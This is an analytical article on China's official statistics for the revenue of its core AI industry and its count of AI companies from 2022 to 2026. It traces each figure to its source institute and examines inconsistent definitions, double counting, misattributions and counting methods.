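# China's official figures on the size of its AI industry and the number of its AI companies

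## What Chinese officials have said, from 2022 to 2026

The Chinese government regularly announces the size of the country's "core" artificial intelligence (AI) industry, in yuan, and its number of AI companies. Most of these figures come from officials of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the main industrial regulator, who tend to present them at conferences. The state news agency Xinhua then reports them in Chinese and English. In June 2022 the minister put the core industry at over 400 billion yuan and the number of companies at over 3,000. On 2 December 2026 Wei Wei, who directs MIIT's science and technology department, put the figures at over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) and over 6,600 companies, as Xinhua reported in *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The best-known figures, 500 to 600 billion yuan and more than 4,500 companies,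 date from between these two announcements.

The "core AI industry" means the businesses that make AI technology, products and services, not those that only use them, though different bodies draw the boundary in different places. The money figure is called "industry scale", a literal translation of the Chinese term. In the breakdown for 2024 in *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (TechNode, 2025), it means revenue, not profit, market value or a share of GDP.

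Officials have a reason to report the size of the core AI industry, because the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets for it in a national AI plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the core industry was to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The targets for "related industries" were 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan. The later announcements look like reports of progress towards the core-industry targets. On 24 June 2022, Xiao Yaqing, then the MIIT minister, told a Tianjin conference that the core industry had passed 400 billion yuan, the target for 2025, according to Global Times' *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan* (2022). On 26 December 2025, a national MIIT conference put the industry at over 1 trillion yuan, the target for 2030, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale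 exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025).

### The bodies and their statements

Two MIIT research institutes produce estimates. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) estimates the industry's size and counts its companies. Yicai Global (2025) reported CAICT's total for 2024 on 24 September 2025, and Liu (2025), in *今年人工智能核心产业规模有望超万亿元*, reported its forecast for 2025 in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) was the source of the 700 billion yuan figure in Global Times' *What does China's $96b AI industry mean for the world?* (2025). According to Global Times' *China's generative AI market to exceed $1.4t in 2023* (2023), CCID also put China's "generative AI market" at more than 10 trillion yuan for 2023. That figure must measure something different from the 700 billion yuan.

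A third institute, the Chinese Institute of New Generation AI Development Strategies (CINGAI) at Nankai University in Tianjin, is outside the ministry. The Tianjin government and the Chinese Academy of Engineering set it up, as Zhu (2024) noted in *Chinese AI Firms Top 4,000, Report Says*. Two other official bodies have also announced totals. Xinhua's *Value of China's core AI industry nears 600 bln yuan* (2025) reports one from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025) reports one from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which publishes statistics on internet use.

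Foreign readers mostly see the numbers in short Xinhua items whose headlines give a figure that the total has passed: *China home to over 4,500 AI companies* (2024), *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025), *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) and *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). Xinhua Silk Road, one of the agency's services, published an early figure from 2023. The state-owned China Daily reported figures given by two vice ministers, in Ma's *China to accelerate AI industry policies* (2023) and in *Growth* (2026).

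| Announced | By whom | Core industry, yuan | Period of the yuan figure | AI companies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2022 | Xiao Yaqing, MIIT minister | over 400 billion | not stated | over 3,000 | Global Times |
| 25 February 2023 | Ren Aiguang, MIIT official | over 500 billion | not stated | nearly 4,000 | Xinhua Silk Road |
| 6 July 2023 | Xu Xiaolan, MIIT vice minister | 500 billion | not stated | over 4,300 | Ma |
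| 20 June 2024 | Shan Zhongde, MIIT vice minister | over 578 billion (from "official data", not Shan) | 2023 | over 4,500 | Xinhua |
| 26 April 2025 | CCID | over 700 billion ("AI industry") | 2024 | – | Global Times |
| 29 May 2025 | Huang Ru, NDRC official | nearly 600 billion | to April 2025 | – | Xinhua |
| July 2025 | CNNIC | over 700 billion ("AI industry") | 2024 | – | People's Posts and Telecommunications News |
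| 24 September 2025 | CAICT | over 900 billion | 2024 | over 5,300 | Yicai Global, Xinhua |
| 14 December 2025 | CAICT | over 1.2 trillion (forecast) | 2025 | – | Liu |
| 26 December 2025 | MIIT national conference | over 1 trillion | 2025 | – | Xinhua |
| 21 January 2026 | Zhang Yunming, MIIT vice minister | over 1.2 trillion (expected) | 2025 | over 6,000 | China Daily |
| 5 March 2026 | Li Lecheng, MIIT minister | over 1.2 trillion | 2025 | over 6,200 | Xinhua |
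| 4 August 2026 | CAICT | over 1.2 trillion (estimate) | 2025 | over 6,600 | Xinhua |
| 2 December 2026 | Wei Wei, MIIT director | over 1.2 trillion | not stated | over 6,600 | Xinhua |

The figures in the yuan column do not form a single series. They fall between April and May 2025, and most of the rise from 578 billion yuan for 2023 to 900 billion for 2024 cannot be growth, because CAICT itself put growth in 2024 at 24 percent.

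### Which institute supplied which number

The 1.2 trillion figure is the easiest to trace. Liu presented it on the front page of the People's Daily on 15 December 2025 as CAICT's preliminary estimate for the year. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）*, its research report on the industry, gives the same figure and a count of over 6,000 companies at the end of 2025.

On 21 January 2026 Vice Minister Zhang Yunming gave the same two figures at a press conference, introducing them with "Industry estimates suggest", in China Daily's translation. Xinhua's report on the press conference, *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026), kept the word "expected" but attributed the figures to the ministry. Six weeks later Li Lecheng gave the industry total on the sidelines of the national legislature. Xinhua's account no longer called it an expectation and said the industry "was valued at more than 1.2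 trillion yuan". The minister was probably repeating the December forecast without the hedge rather than citing full-year data, because Xinhua still described the total as a CAICT estimate in August.

The industry size and company count that Wei Wei gave in December 2026 match those in CAICT's August release. In that release, the industry size is for 2025 and the company count is for June 2026. The December headline total therefore describes the industry in 2025, not late 2026, and CAICT had first published it as a forecast a year before Wei's statement.

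CAICT also appears to be the source of the recent company counts. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives CAICT's count as over 5,100 Chinese AI companies in July 2025. The count rose to 5,300 in September, 6,000 at the end of the year and 6,600 in June 2026. Li's figure of 6,200 fits this series, although Li named no institute in Xinhua's report.

CNNIC published the 700 billion figure in July 2025, along with a remark that growth had exceeded 20 percent for several consecutive years. Global Times had printed the same total and remark in April and credited CCID, so both almost certainly came from CCID.

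The sources of the figures for years before 2025 are hard to trace. Global Times and Xinhua Silk Road named no institute behind Xiao's and Ren's numbers. CCID seems an unlikely source for Ren's. Global Times' *Nation's AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year* (2023), which covers Ren's speech, also includes a CCID forecast of 600 billion yuan in 2026, after compound growth of 24.8 percent a year. Working back at that rate gives about 250 billion yuan for 2022, half of what Ren had announced.

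The source of the 578 billion figure for 2023 is even less clear. Xinhua called it "official data", while Global Times' *China boasts 4,400 AI firms as sector leads industrial transformation* (2024) attributed it to a CINGAI report. But CINGAI's *中国新一代人工智能科技产业发展报告（2024）* (2024) used the older 500 billion figure, taken from MIIT, as its headline total. Reports also differ on the growth rate. Most outlets gave 13.9 percent, but CGTN's *Data becomes the commanding height of AI competition in China* (2024), citing a report from an internet industry conference, gave 18 percent for the same total. The lower rate implies about 508 billion for 2022 and the higher one about 490 billion, so only the lower rate fits Ren's "over 500 billion".

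### How dates and attributions drift

CAICT's September 2025 release put the industry's size at 900 billion yuan for 2024 and the number of AI companies at 5,300 as of September 2025. By January 2026, CCID Think Tank's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026) had given both figures as MIIT data "as of September 2025". One MIIT institute had thus misdated another's estimate of the industry's size and credited it to their parent ministry. The error affects growth calculations. If 900 billion yuan is treated as the September total and compared with 1.2 trillion for the full year, the industry seems to have added 300 billion yuan in a single quarter.

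A month later, China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) attributed the count of over 6,000 companies to the National Bureau of Statistics, the agency that compiles GDP. It also gave the 1.2 trillion figure for 2026 instead of 2025, with growth of nearly 30 percent. The attribution and the year both conflict with what CAICT and MIIT had published in the preceding weeks. The attribution is more misleading, because it makes an institute's estimate seem as authoritative as the national accounts.

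Old totals also remain in use. Ren announced "over 500 billion" in February 2023, and Global Times treated it as a figure for 2022. CINGAI dated 500 billion to June 2023. In January 2024, the state broadcaster CCTV still gave it as the current total in *我国人工智能企业数量超4400家 算力总规模全球第二* (2024). Global Times led with it again that June, then gave the newer figure of 578 billion a few paragraphs later.

Similarly, the "nearly 600 billion" of 2025 is probably the 2023 total of 578 billion, rounded up and given a later date. Chen (2025), in *人工智能产业，大爆发*, dated it to the end of 2024, and Huang Ru of the NDRC dated it to April 2025. But if the figure described the end of 2024, the industry had grown by less than 4 percent that year, while CCID reported growth of more than 20 percent and CAICT reported 24 percent. Neither Chen nor the NDRC's announcement settles the question.

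The translations also differ. "Industry scale" became "revenues" in Global Times, "market size" in Ma's article and "output value" in CGTN's *Value of China's AI industry hit 1.2 tln yuan in 2025* (2026). Economists treat these as different quantities. "Output value" is the riskiest translation because readers may compare it with GDP, which counts only value added (output minus the inputs that firms buy from one another).

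### Several figures at once

Reports from the World Intelligence Expo, which opened in Tianjin on 20 June 2024, gave three different counts of China's AI companies. Shan Zhongde put the number at over 4,500. Global Times reported more than 4,400, citing a new report by CINGAI. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) gave a figure of over 4,000, citing a report from the expo. Zhu cited the same figure and named CINGAI as the report's publisher.

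CINGAI's text explains most of these differences. The figure of over 4,400 came from MIIT. CINGAI's researchers quoted it in their summary and dated it to June 2023, so it was a year old. (It is also a little odd that Xu Xiaolan announced a lower figure, over 4,300, in July 2023.) The figure of over 4,000 presumably rounds CINGAI's own sample of 4,311 firms, for which data collection ended on 31 December 2023. Shan's figure of over 4,500 was the most recent. CGTN dated it to March 2024, and it also appears as a count of "core" AI companies in *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), an official report on the country's digital development. Journalists at one event had therefore reported an old ministry count, a new ministry count and a research sample, each as the number of AI companies in China.

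The yuan figures for 2024 are further apart. Between March and September 2025, Chen's article gave nearly 600 billion, CCID and CNNIC gave over 700 billion, and CAICT gave over 900 billion. The lowest figure may actually be for 2023, which would explain part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from differences in how the institutes define the industry. The choice of source changes the 2024 total by some 300 billion yuan, while growth that year, at CAICT's rate, was about 175 billion.

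## How the yuan figure is defined and measured

CAICT's total for 2024 is the highest of those three, and its breakdown shows roughly what the institute counts. CAICT divides the industry into a foundation segment (computing and other infrastructure), models and frameworks (frameworks are software tools for building and training models), and applications. According to TechNode, the foundation segment had revenue of 309.9 billion yuan in 2024 (about 34 percent of the total), models and frameworks 31.5 billion (about 3.5 percent), and applications 566.5 billion (about 62 percent).

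Applications account for most of the yuan figure, and models for very little. Phones, computers and connected vehicles with AI functions drove the growth in applications. People would buy many of these products without the AI, so the total depends heavily on how much of their price CAICT counts.

*国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）*, a government guide to AI standards, describes the application layer as the use of AI technology in industry. Taken literally, this description would include businesses that only use AI, which the "core" label should exclude. CAICT probably reads it more narrowly, as covering products and services that contain AI, since the combined revenue of all businesses that use AI would far exceed 566.5 billion yuan.

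As 许 (2026) reported in *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%*, CAICT's August 2026 release gave growth rates and shares for 2025 but no amounts for the segments. The 2025 amounts can be calculated from the 2024 revenues and the growth rates, and the 2023 amounts by reversing the calculation.

| Segment | 2023, billion yuan (implied) | Growth in 2024 | 2024, billion yuan | Growth in 2025 | 2025, billion yuan (implied) |
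|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 201 | 54% | 309.9 | 59% | 493 |
| Models and frameworks | 27 | 18% | 31.5 | 189% | 91 |
| Applications | 501 | 13% | 566.5 | 22% | 691 |
| Total | 729 | 24% | 907.9 | 40% | 1,275 |

The result for 2025, about 1.27 trillion yuan, matches the announced "over 1.2 trillion" and the announced growth of 40 percent. The implied shares are also within a percentage point of the 38, 7 and 55 percent CAICT published. The 2024 and 2025 totals therefore almost certainly belong to one series and are comparable. The foundation segment added about 183 billion yuan in 2025, half of the total increase. The model segment grew fastest but added only about 60 billion.

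On 24 November 2026, Yao Jia, a deputy director of MIIT's science and technology department, estimated the core industry at over 750 billion yuan for the first half of the year, according to 央视新闻's *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026). Doubling that gives 1.5 trillion yuan, about 18 percent more than in 2025, but growth could be well above 18 percent because the second half of a year is usually larger than the first in a growing industry. Yao's estimate came without a figure for the first half of 2025 that would allow a direct comparison. Eight days later the ministry's headline figure was again "over 1.2 trillion", which 央视网's *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (2026) presented as the industry's current size.

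### Mixed companies and double counting

CAICT does not appear to have published its method. In its January 2026 research report, CAICT introduces the totals as "by CAICT's estimate" and then discusses technology. The table of contents has no chapter on measurement, and none of the charts and tables it lists breaks the total down. When Wang Aihua, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, released the 2024 estimate, the institute argued that measuring the industry was important groundwork for policy. 孙 (2025) reported both the argument and the estimate in *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元* but gave no method.

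The gap matters because the total could change a great deal depending on how much of a product's revenue CAICT counts as AI revenue. Suppose a phone with AI functions sells for 4,000 yuan and contains an AI chip that cost the phone maker 1,000 yuan. CAICT could count the full 4,000 yuan, only the 1,000 yuan for the chip, or something in between. The same choice arises for a carmaker that sells a driver-assistance system as part of a car, and for an internet company that earns most of its money from advertising.

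If CAICT counts a 4,000-yuan phone under applications and the 1,000-yuan chip inside it under foundation, it counts the chip twice and adds 5,000 yuan to the industry total. The segments for 2024 add up to 907.9 billion yuan, and CAICT announced "over 900 billion", so it seems to deduct nothing when it adds them together. If it removes sales between AI companies, it must do so when it estimates each segment.

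Splitting AI revenue from other revenue would be hard for any statistician. In *人工智能统计与核算问题研究*, Peng, Peng and Chen (2022), three economists at Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, wrote that AI is usually part of other hardware or software, and that one company often has several activities but statisticians class it by the one that adds the most value. They drafted a classification that links AI to China's standard industry codes and marked most of the codes with an asterisk, the usual sign in Chinese classifications that only part of an industry belongs. The few codes without one include industrial robots, drones and wearable devices.

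*Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) documents a method for one region. It includes some industries in full and adds other companies found through a keyword search. The method is crude (it covers all computer manufacturing, for instance), but outsiders can see where it overcounts and adjust for it, which they cannot do for CAICT's total.

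### The break between 2023 and 2024

CAICT's growth rate for 2024 implies that the industry's size in 2023 was about 730 billion yuan, but a report released at the Tianjin expo in June 2024 put it at 578.4 billion, as Yan noted. The two estimates differ by about 150 billion yuan, so the figures before and after September 2025 do not form one series.

The source of the lower estimate is unclear, but it seems to be CCID. Adding 21 percent to 578.4 billion gives almost exactly the 700 billion that CCID and CNNIC gave for 2024, and that rate fits the growth reported by People's Posts and Telecommunications News. Yan's article also puts the "market size" of generative AI at about 14.4 trillion yuan, which is compatible with CCID's estimate of more than 10 trillion. CINGAI is probably not the source, because its own report used a different total.

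Yan put 2023 growth at 13.9 percent, which contradicts CNNIC's statement that growth had exceeded 20 percent for several years. CCID is therefore only a plausible source for the 578.4 billion yuan figure.

Without a method for either estimate, nobody outside the institutes can tell whether the scope, the method, or both changed. The gap can't be explained by the older estimate leaving out a whole segment. CAICT's figures for 2023 come to 528 billion yuan without the foundation segment and 702 billion without models and frameworks, and neither is close to the older estimate of 578 billion. It is probably a coincidence that leaving out the foundation segment for 2024 gives 598 billion, close to the "nearly 600 billion" that officials gave in 2025, since the same subtraction fails for 2023. Most likely, the two institutes drew different boundaries within the segments, perhaps around devices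 such as phones and cars.

The terms used in the announcements do not show where the series breaks. *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放* (王, 2023) reports that the vice minister who announced 500 billion yuan in July 2023 called it the scale of the "core industry". CAICT's report of January 2026 uses the same term for its much larger totals, which belong to a different series, while 孙 and 许 give those totals for the "AI industry", without "core".

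On CAICT's figures alone, the industry grew by 75 percent from 2023 to 2025. Comparing 578 billion yuan for 2023 with 1.27 trillion for 2025 gives growth of 120 percent, because the later figure comes from a different estimate that was already 26 percent higher for 2023. Taking the "nearly 600 billion" of May 2025 at face value is more misleading, because it makes the industry seem to have doubled within months.

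The break also affects comparisons with the government's target of 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which CAICT's total easily passed in 2025. If the older estimate had grown at CAICT's rates, it would have reached almost exactly 1 trillion yuan that year, just enough to meet the target five years early. However, those rates may not apply under the older definition.

### Rival totals

In April 2026, CCID put the revenue of China's "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025, up from 2 trillion in 2023, according to *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026). The 2025 figure is nearly four times CAICT's total for the same year, although both institutes use the word "core".

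| Source of the total | 2023, billion yuan | 2024, billion yuan | 2025, billion yuan | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report at the Tianjin expo, 2024 | 578 | – | – | "core AI industry", boundary not stated |
| CCID and CNNIC, 2025 | about 580 (implied) | over 700 | – | "AI industry", boundary not stated |
| CAICT, 2025 and 2026 | 729 (implied) | 908 | 1,275 (implied) | foundation; models and frameworks; applications |
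| CCID, 2026 | 2,000 | about 3,100 (at constant growth) | 4,770 | "core industries for smart economy", or core industries "powered by" AI |

CCID's wording suggests that it counts a wider range of industries than CAICT, whose segments cover infrastructure, models and products with AI in them. "Core industries for smart economy" could also include industries that depend on AI without selling it, and something like that would have to explain the additional 3.5 trillion yuan. This is a guess, because Ma's article does not list the industries. CCID's total also grew faster, by 54 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 32 percent for CAICT's.

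CCID's new total does not fit its own earlier ones either. Assuming a constant growth rate, the new series implies about 3.1 trillion yuan for 2024, more than four times the 700 billion that CCID had previously given for that year. CCID's forecast from early 2023 implied only about 310 billion yuan for 2023, but it now reports 2 trillion. CCID must have changed what it measures, so a CCID figure cited without the year and the label is ambiguous.

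Beijing's core AI industries were worth nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024, half the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025). That share implies a national total of about 700 billion yuan. If the total were CAICT's 908 billion, Beijing's share would be 39 percent. The city was evidently using the CCID and CNNIC figure, which was current when it published the claim in June 2025.

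Beijing's own total had also changed. Six months earlier, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024) had forecast just over 300 billion yuan for the same year, with growth of more than 12 percent. From the same base, 350 billion would mean growth of about 30 percent. A change of definition seems more likely than a low forecast, because a forecast made in mid-December should not be nearly 50 billion yuan too low.

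Shanghai's AI companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan produced 118 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025, up 29 percent, according to China Daily's *City's economic engine developing rapidly and shows great promise* (2025). That implies about 91 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024 and, at that rate, roughly 366 billion for the whole year, probably more if output rose during the year. Beijing and Shanghai together would then come to about 715 billion yuan, which is more than the CCID and CNNIC figure for the whole country and 79 percent of CAICT's national total.

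The two cities' figures are too high to fit CAICT's regional shares. China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026) reported that CAICT attributes more than 80 percent of the 2025 total to five regions: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong. If the two cities had 79 percent between them, very little would remain for the other three regions, even though Guangdong is home to Huawei and Tencent. The cities must be counting more than CAICT does. They may define the industry more broadly, or include everything that locally registered companies earn across the country. In either case, the regional totals will not add up to CAICT's national total.

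### Revenue, value added and GDP

CAICT's figure adds up revenue rather than value added, which is what GDP measures. The two companies in the phone example have a combined revenue of 5,000 yuan, but they contribute at most 4,000 yuan to GDP, the price of the finished phone. If the phone maker bought the chipmaker, their combined revenue would fall to 4,000 yuan even if they produced the same goods. If the chip were imported instead, the phone maker's revenue would still be 4,000 yuan, but at most 3,000 yuan would count towards China's GDP, because the 1,000 yuan spent on the chip is subtracted. This matters for the foundation segment, where a server that a Chinese company builds around imported processors adds its full price to industry revenue.

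China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes value added for a broader sector, the core industries of the digital economy. *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital Economy* (2025) puts the sector's 2024 value added at 14.09 trillion yuan, or 10.5 percent of GDP. The bureau defines the sector, matches it to 126 subcategories of the standard industry classification, and names its calculation method and main data sources, which include the national economic census. It gives subtotals for the manufacture of digital products, services for those products, the application of digital technology, and industries that run on data, but no separate figure for AI.

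The bureau's percentage implies a GDP of about 134 trillion yuan in 2024. CAICT's 908 billion yuan equals 0.7 percent of that, but AI's true share of the economy must be smaller, because the 908 billion includes inputs that companies bought from one another or from abroad. CCID's 4.77 trillion yuan was 13.7 percent of the digital industry's revenue, which puts that revenue at about 35 trillion yuan in 2025. Comparing this with the bureau's 14 trillion for 2024 suggests that value added in the digital sector is about two-fifths of revenue. At that ratio, CAICT's AI industry would have contributed about 370 billion yuan, or a little under 0.3 percent of GDP. This estimate is rough because the years and the industry boundaries do not quite match.

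The error is greater with CCID's larger total of 4.77 trillion yuan. Dividing that by the bureau's 14.09 trillion would make AI about a third of the core digital economy. CCID compares revenue with revenue and gets 13.7 percent.

A proper figure for AI's value added would need a separate set of accounts. Peng, Peng and Chen sketched a "satellite account" that would regroup data from the national accounts around AI. The United States had no such figure either when Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, wrote *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They set out how such a figure might fit into standard national accounts and wrote that "little is known about the production of AI" and its contribution to growth.

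Revenue is also a poor indicator of profit. Zhu and colleagues applied their method to an area they call "Region A" and found that its core AI industry's revenue rose by 11.6 percent in 2024 while total profit fell by 2.1 percent. Providers of computing power made a loss. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak profits partly to heavy earlier spending on research and development.

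## How the companies are counted

Xinhua attributed the count of "more than 4,500" companies to official figures, but neither MIIT nor CAICT appears to have published the list of companies or the criteria for inclusion. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a particular company is on the list, or whether its compilers require a minimum amount of AI revenue, count subsidiaries separately or remove companies that close.

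The best available substitute is a separate sample of 4,311 companies in CINGAI's 2024 report. It is similar in size and date, and CINGAI describes the companies in some detail.

### Who is on CINGAI's list

CINGAI's researchers started with 12,283 companies in the institute's database and kept the 35 percent they placed in the core industry. Their definition follows the usual meaning of "core" and sets no threshold, so a company with one AI product among hundreds could qualify.

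The typical company in the count is small and sells an AI application rather than developing large models. About 68 percent of the companies have fewer than 200 employees, and just under 8 percent have more than 1,000. CINGAI places 2,650 companies (61 percent) in the application layer, 1,233 in the technology layer and 428 in the foundation layer.

Many of the companies did not start out in AI. CINGAI notes that those founded before 2010 are mostly technology firms and traditional businesses that moved into AI by doing their own research or bringing in outside technology. Some are very large. CINGAI also ranked the companies by their technology partnerships, using public online sources. Huawei came first, the state-owned phone operator China Mobile sixth, and Haier, best known for refrigerators and washing machines, nineteenth.

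The carmakers SAIC, Geely and FAW appear in the same data only as outside partners. CINGAI describes them as companies making their own industries more intelligent, which makes them users of AI rather than producers. It counts Haier as a producer, presumably because of its smart-home products. But Geely sells cars with AI functions, and another list-maker could reasonably include both Haier and Geely or neither.

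CINGAI also counts some parts of a corporate group separately. Its 20 best-connected companies include Alibaba and Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and Tencent Cloud, and Huawei and Huawei Cloud, so they represent at most 17 independent businesses. The effect on the whole list is probably much smaller, since most small companies have no such subsidiaries. If the ministry also counts subsidiaries separately, a group could add to the national total just by reorganizing.

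Of the 4,311 companies, 672 are listed on a stock exchange, and 83 of those (about 12 percent) each had revenue of more than 10 billion yuan in 2022. Their combined revenue was at least 830 billion yuan, well above the 500 billion that MIIT was then giving for the entire core industry. If the ministry's list includes similar companies, it counts each one as a whole company, but its yuan figure can cover only part of their revenue. Dividing the 2023 yuan figure by the number of companies (578 billion by 4,500) gives about 130 million yuan per company, but this is therefore not the average revenue of any actual group of companies.

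CINGAI's sample grew 96 percent, from 2,200 companies in the 2023 report to 4,311 in the 2024 report, because the researchers widened it. The increase therefore does not measure the industry's growth. CINGAI's earlier report, based on data for 2021, called its 2,200 companies "backbone" enterprises and said that they made up the core industry sector. The 2024 report describes all 4,311 as core companies.

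The added companies seem less prominent than the original ones. While the sample almost doubled, the number of partnerships in CINGAI's data rose by only 9 percent, from 83,815 to 91,158. That is about 3.5 new partnerships for each added company, compared with 38 per company in the old sample. Further searching would presumably turn up more such companies, so the length of a list depends partly on how thoroughly its compilers look for them.

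### Beijing's share of two lists

According to the Beijing Municipal Government, the city had over 2,400 AI companies in 2024, half the national total. CINGAI places 29 percent of its sample, about 1,250 companies, in Beijing.

| List | In Beijing | Elsewhere in China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINGAI, end of 2023 | about 1,250 | about 3,060 | 4,311 |
| Beijing government, 2024 | over 2,400 | about 2,400 (implied) | about 4,800 (implied) |

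The two totals differ by only about 11 percent, but the lists behind them must be quite different. At least 1,150 of the companies that Beijing counts are missing from CINGAI's sample. Outside the capital, CINGAI counts some 650 more companies than Beijing's claim implies. The difference in dates can't explain this, because Beijing would have had to nearly double its number of AI companies within a year while the rest of the country lost a fifth of its own.

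Beijing may have counted its own companies under a broader definition and divided the result by a national total that someone else had compiled under a narrower one. The "half" would then not be a true share, because some of the 2,400 companies would be missing from the national total. Alternatively, the city and the ministry may have used the same list, with a much higher proportion of Beijing companies than CINGAI's. We can't tell which explanation is right without the lists. Either way, two counts can both reach about 4,500 even if a large share of the companies they include are different.

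### A method with published rules

Zhu and colleagues describe each step of the regional method mentioned above. Two of them work at Zhejiang Gongshang University and the third at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics. They proposed the method themselves, and MIIT's number does not come from it. In their 2026 conference paper, they write that there is "an urgent need" for a statistical monitoring system for the AI industry, which suggests that the official statistics still lacked one.

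They first divide the core industry into four categories. Then they pick out the industries in China's standard industry classification that they regard as belonging entirely to one of these categories. Their catalogue for Zhejiang, a province south of Shanghai, contains 29 such industries, and every company in them counts as an AI company.

| Category | Industries included in full | Examples |
|---|---|---|
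| Computing power services | 9 | chip design, chip making, computer manufacturing, internet access |
| Data services | 6 | data processing and storage, internet search, digital content for animation and games |
| Algorithm models | 7 | support software, financial information services, internet lifestyle platforms |
| Intelligent terminals | 7 | industrial robots, drones, wearable devices, 3D printers |

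This step brings in many companies that few people would call AI companies, such as a maker of chips for washing machines. Internet lifestyle platforms, which include food delivery and ride-hailing services, count under "algorithm models" even if they buy all their AI from someone else. But statisticians can apply the rule without judging each company, because every company in the official registers already has an industry code.

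In the second step, Zhu and colleagues looked for AI companies in all the other industries. They compiled a dictionary of 110 keywords and searched for them in each company record's description of the firm's main activities or products. Any company with a match becomes a candidate. Some keywords are specific to AI, such as "deep learning" and "speech recognition", but others are much broader, including "blockchain", "database", "integrated circuits" and "computer". A company that maintains databases for hospitals would become a candidate even if it did no AI work.

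The dictionary also looks dated for a 2026 paper. It includes "support vector machine" and "long short-term memory", two techniques that were prominent before the current generation of AI, but not "large language model" or "generative AI". Most developers of large models would probably still match on "artificial intelligence", but the dictionary could miss a company that describes its business only in the newer terms.

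In the third step, government departments check whether each candidate produces core AI goods or services, and statisticians then assign the confirmed companies to the four categories. This check is important because the keywords produce so many candidates. But the paper doesn't name the departments or give criteria for the check, so two provinces could use the same dictionary and produce quite different lists. Companies from the 29 industries do not go through the check.

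The number of core AI companies in "Region A" grew by 14.7 percent in 2024, but Zhu and colleagues give no absolute number. Region A is probably Zhejiang, since the catalogue is for that province and an abstract of the same work, *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026), describes the calculations as provincial pilots.

Applying the method nationwide might well produce a count far above 4,500, because so many companies make electronics, write software or run internet platforms. The total would rise further if statisticians later added businesses that apply AI in other fields, which Zhu and colleagues want to include "when conditions mature".

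### CAICT's draft standards

The ministry has started work on common rules. In March 2025 it circulated a plan for new industry standards and invited comments. Most of the AI items concern technical matters such as software for steel mills or digital avatars, but the last two are a reference for defining the boundary of the AI industry and a method for identifying AI companies. The plan lists CAICT as the first drafter of both, followed by a Beijing technology centre, an AI society in Jiangsu province and an AI industry association in Shenzhen.

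Both standards are "recommended", which in China means voluntary, and the plan allowed 12 months for each. The ministry's AI standards committee is responsible for them, and the proposal to set up that committee placed its secretariat at CAICT. The institute that counts the companies is therefore also writing the rules for counting them and helping to run the committee that handles those rules. This has a practical advantage, since CAICT has more experience with the problem than anyone else. However, an independent check would have to come from another organization, and publishing the criteria would make one possible.

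The plan gives only the titles of the two standards, not the criteria. In August 2026, after the 12 months should have ended, China Daily reported that CAICT had led the drafting and that the standards were meant to give statistics, policymaking and business a common basis. It did not report that the ministry had issued them, nor did it explain how a company qualifies. Important details, such as any minimum share of revenue from AI and how subsidiaries are treated, therefore remain unknown.

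MIIT announced a count of "more than 4,500" AI companies in June 2024, nine months before it proposed a standard method for identifying them. CAICT may have had a consistent internal rule by then, but the ministry evidently saw a need for a shared one. The new standards could make later counts hard to compare with earlier ones. CAICT's count rose by about 600 in the first half of 2026, while the standards were being prepared, and it isn't clear whether the institute used the same criteria throughout.

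### "Eleven an hour"

In September 2025, Vice Minister Xin Guobin said at an expo in Chongqing that China had more than 5,000 AI companies. Xinhua's *China home to over 5,000 AI companies* (2025) reports that, according to ministry data, the country had just over 1,400 five years earlier. On the website of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, Longgang Media Convergence Group's *The number of artificial intelligence enterprises has exceeded 5000 in China* (2025) gives the average growth as about 11 new companies per hour.

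That rate is far too high. Longgang's starting figure is 1,454 companies in 2020, so the increase to 5,000 is 3,546. Over five years, or about 43,800 hours, that is about one new company every 12 hours. At 11 an hour, China would have gained more than 480,000 AI companies. The writer probably reversed a statement that one new company had appeared every 11 hours, which would be correct for an increase of about 4,000.

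Even the corrected rate measures only the net change in the count of companies, not how fast people founded them. The count also rises when an existing company moves into AI or when the list-maker widens the search. The starting figure may come from a different list, because Longgang Media Convergence Group took it from the *China Internet Development Report 2021*, not from the ministry.

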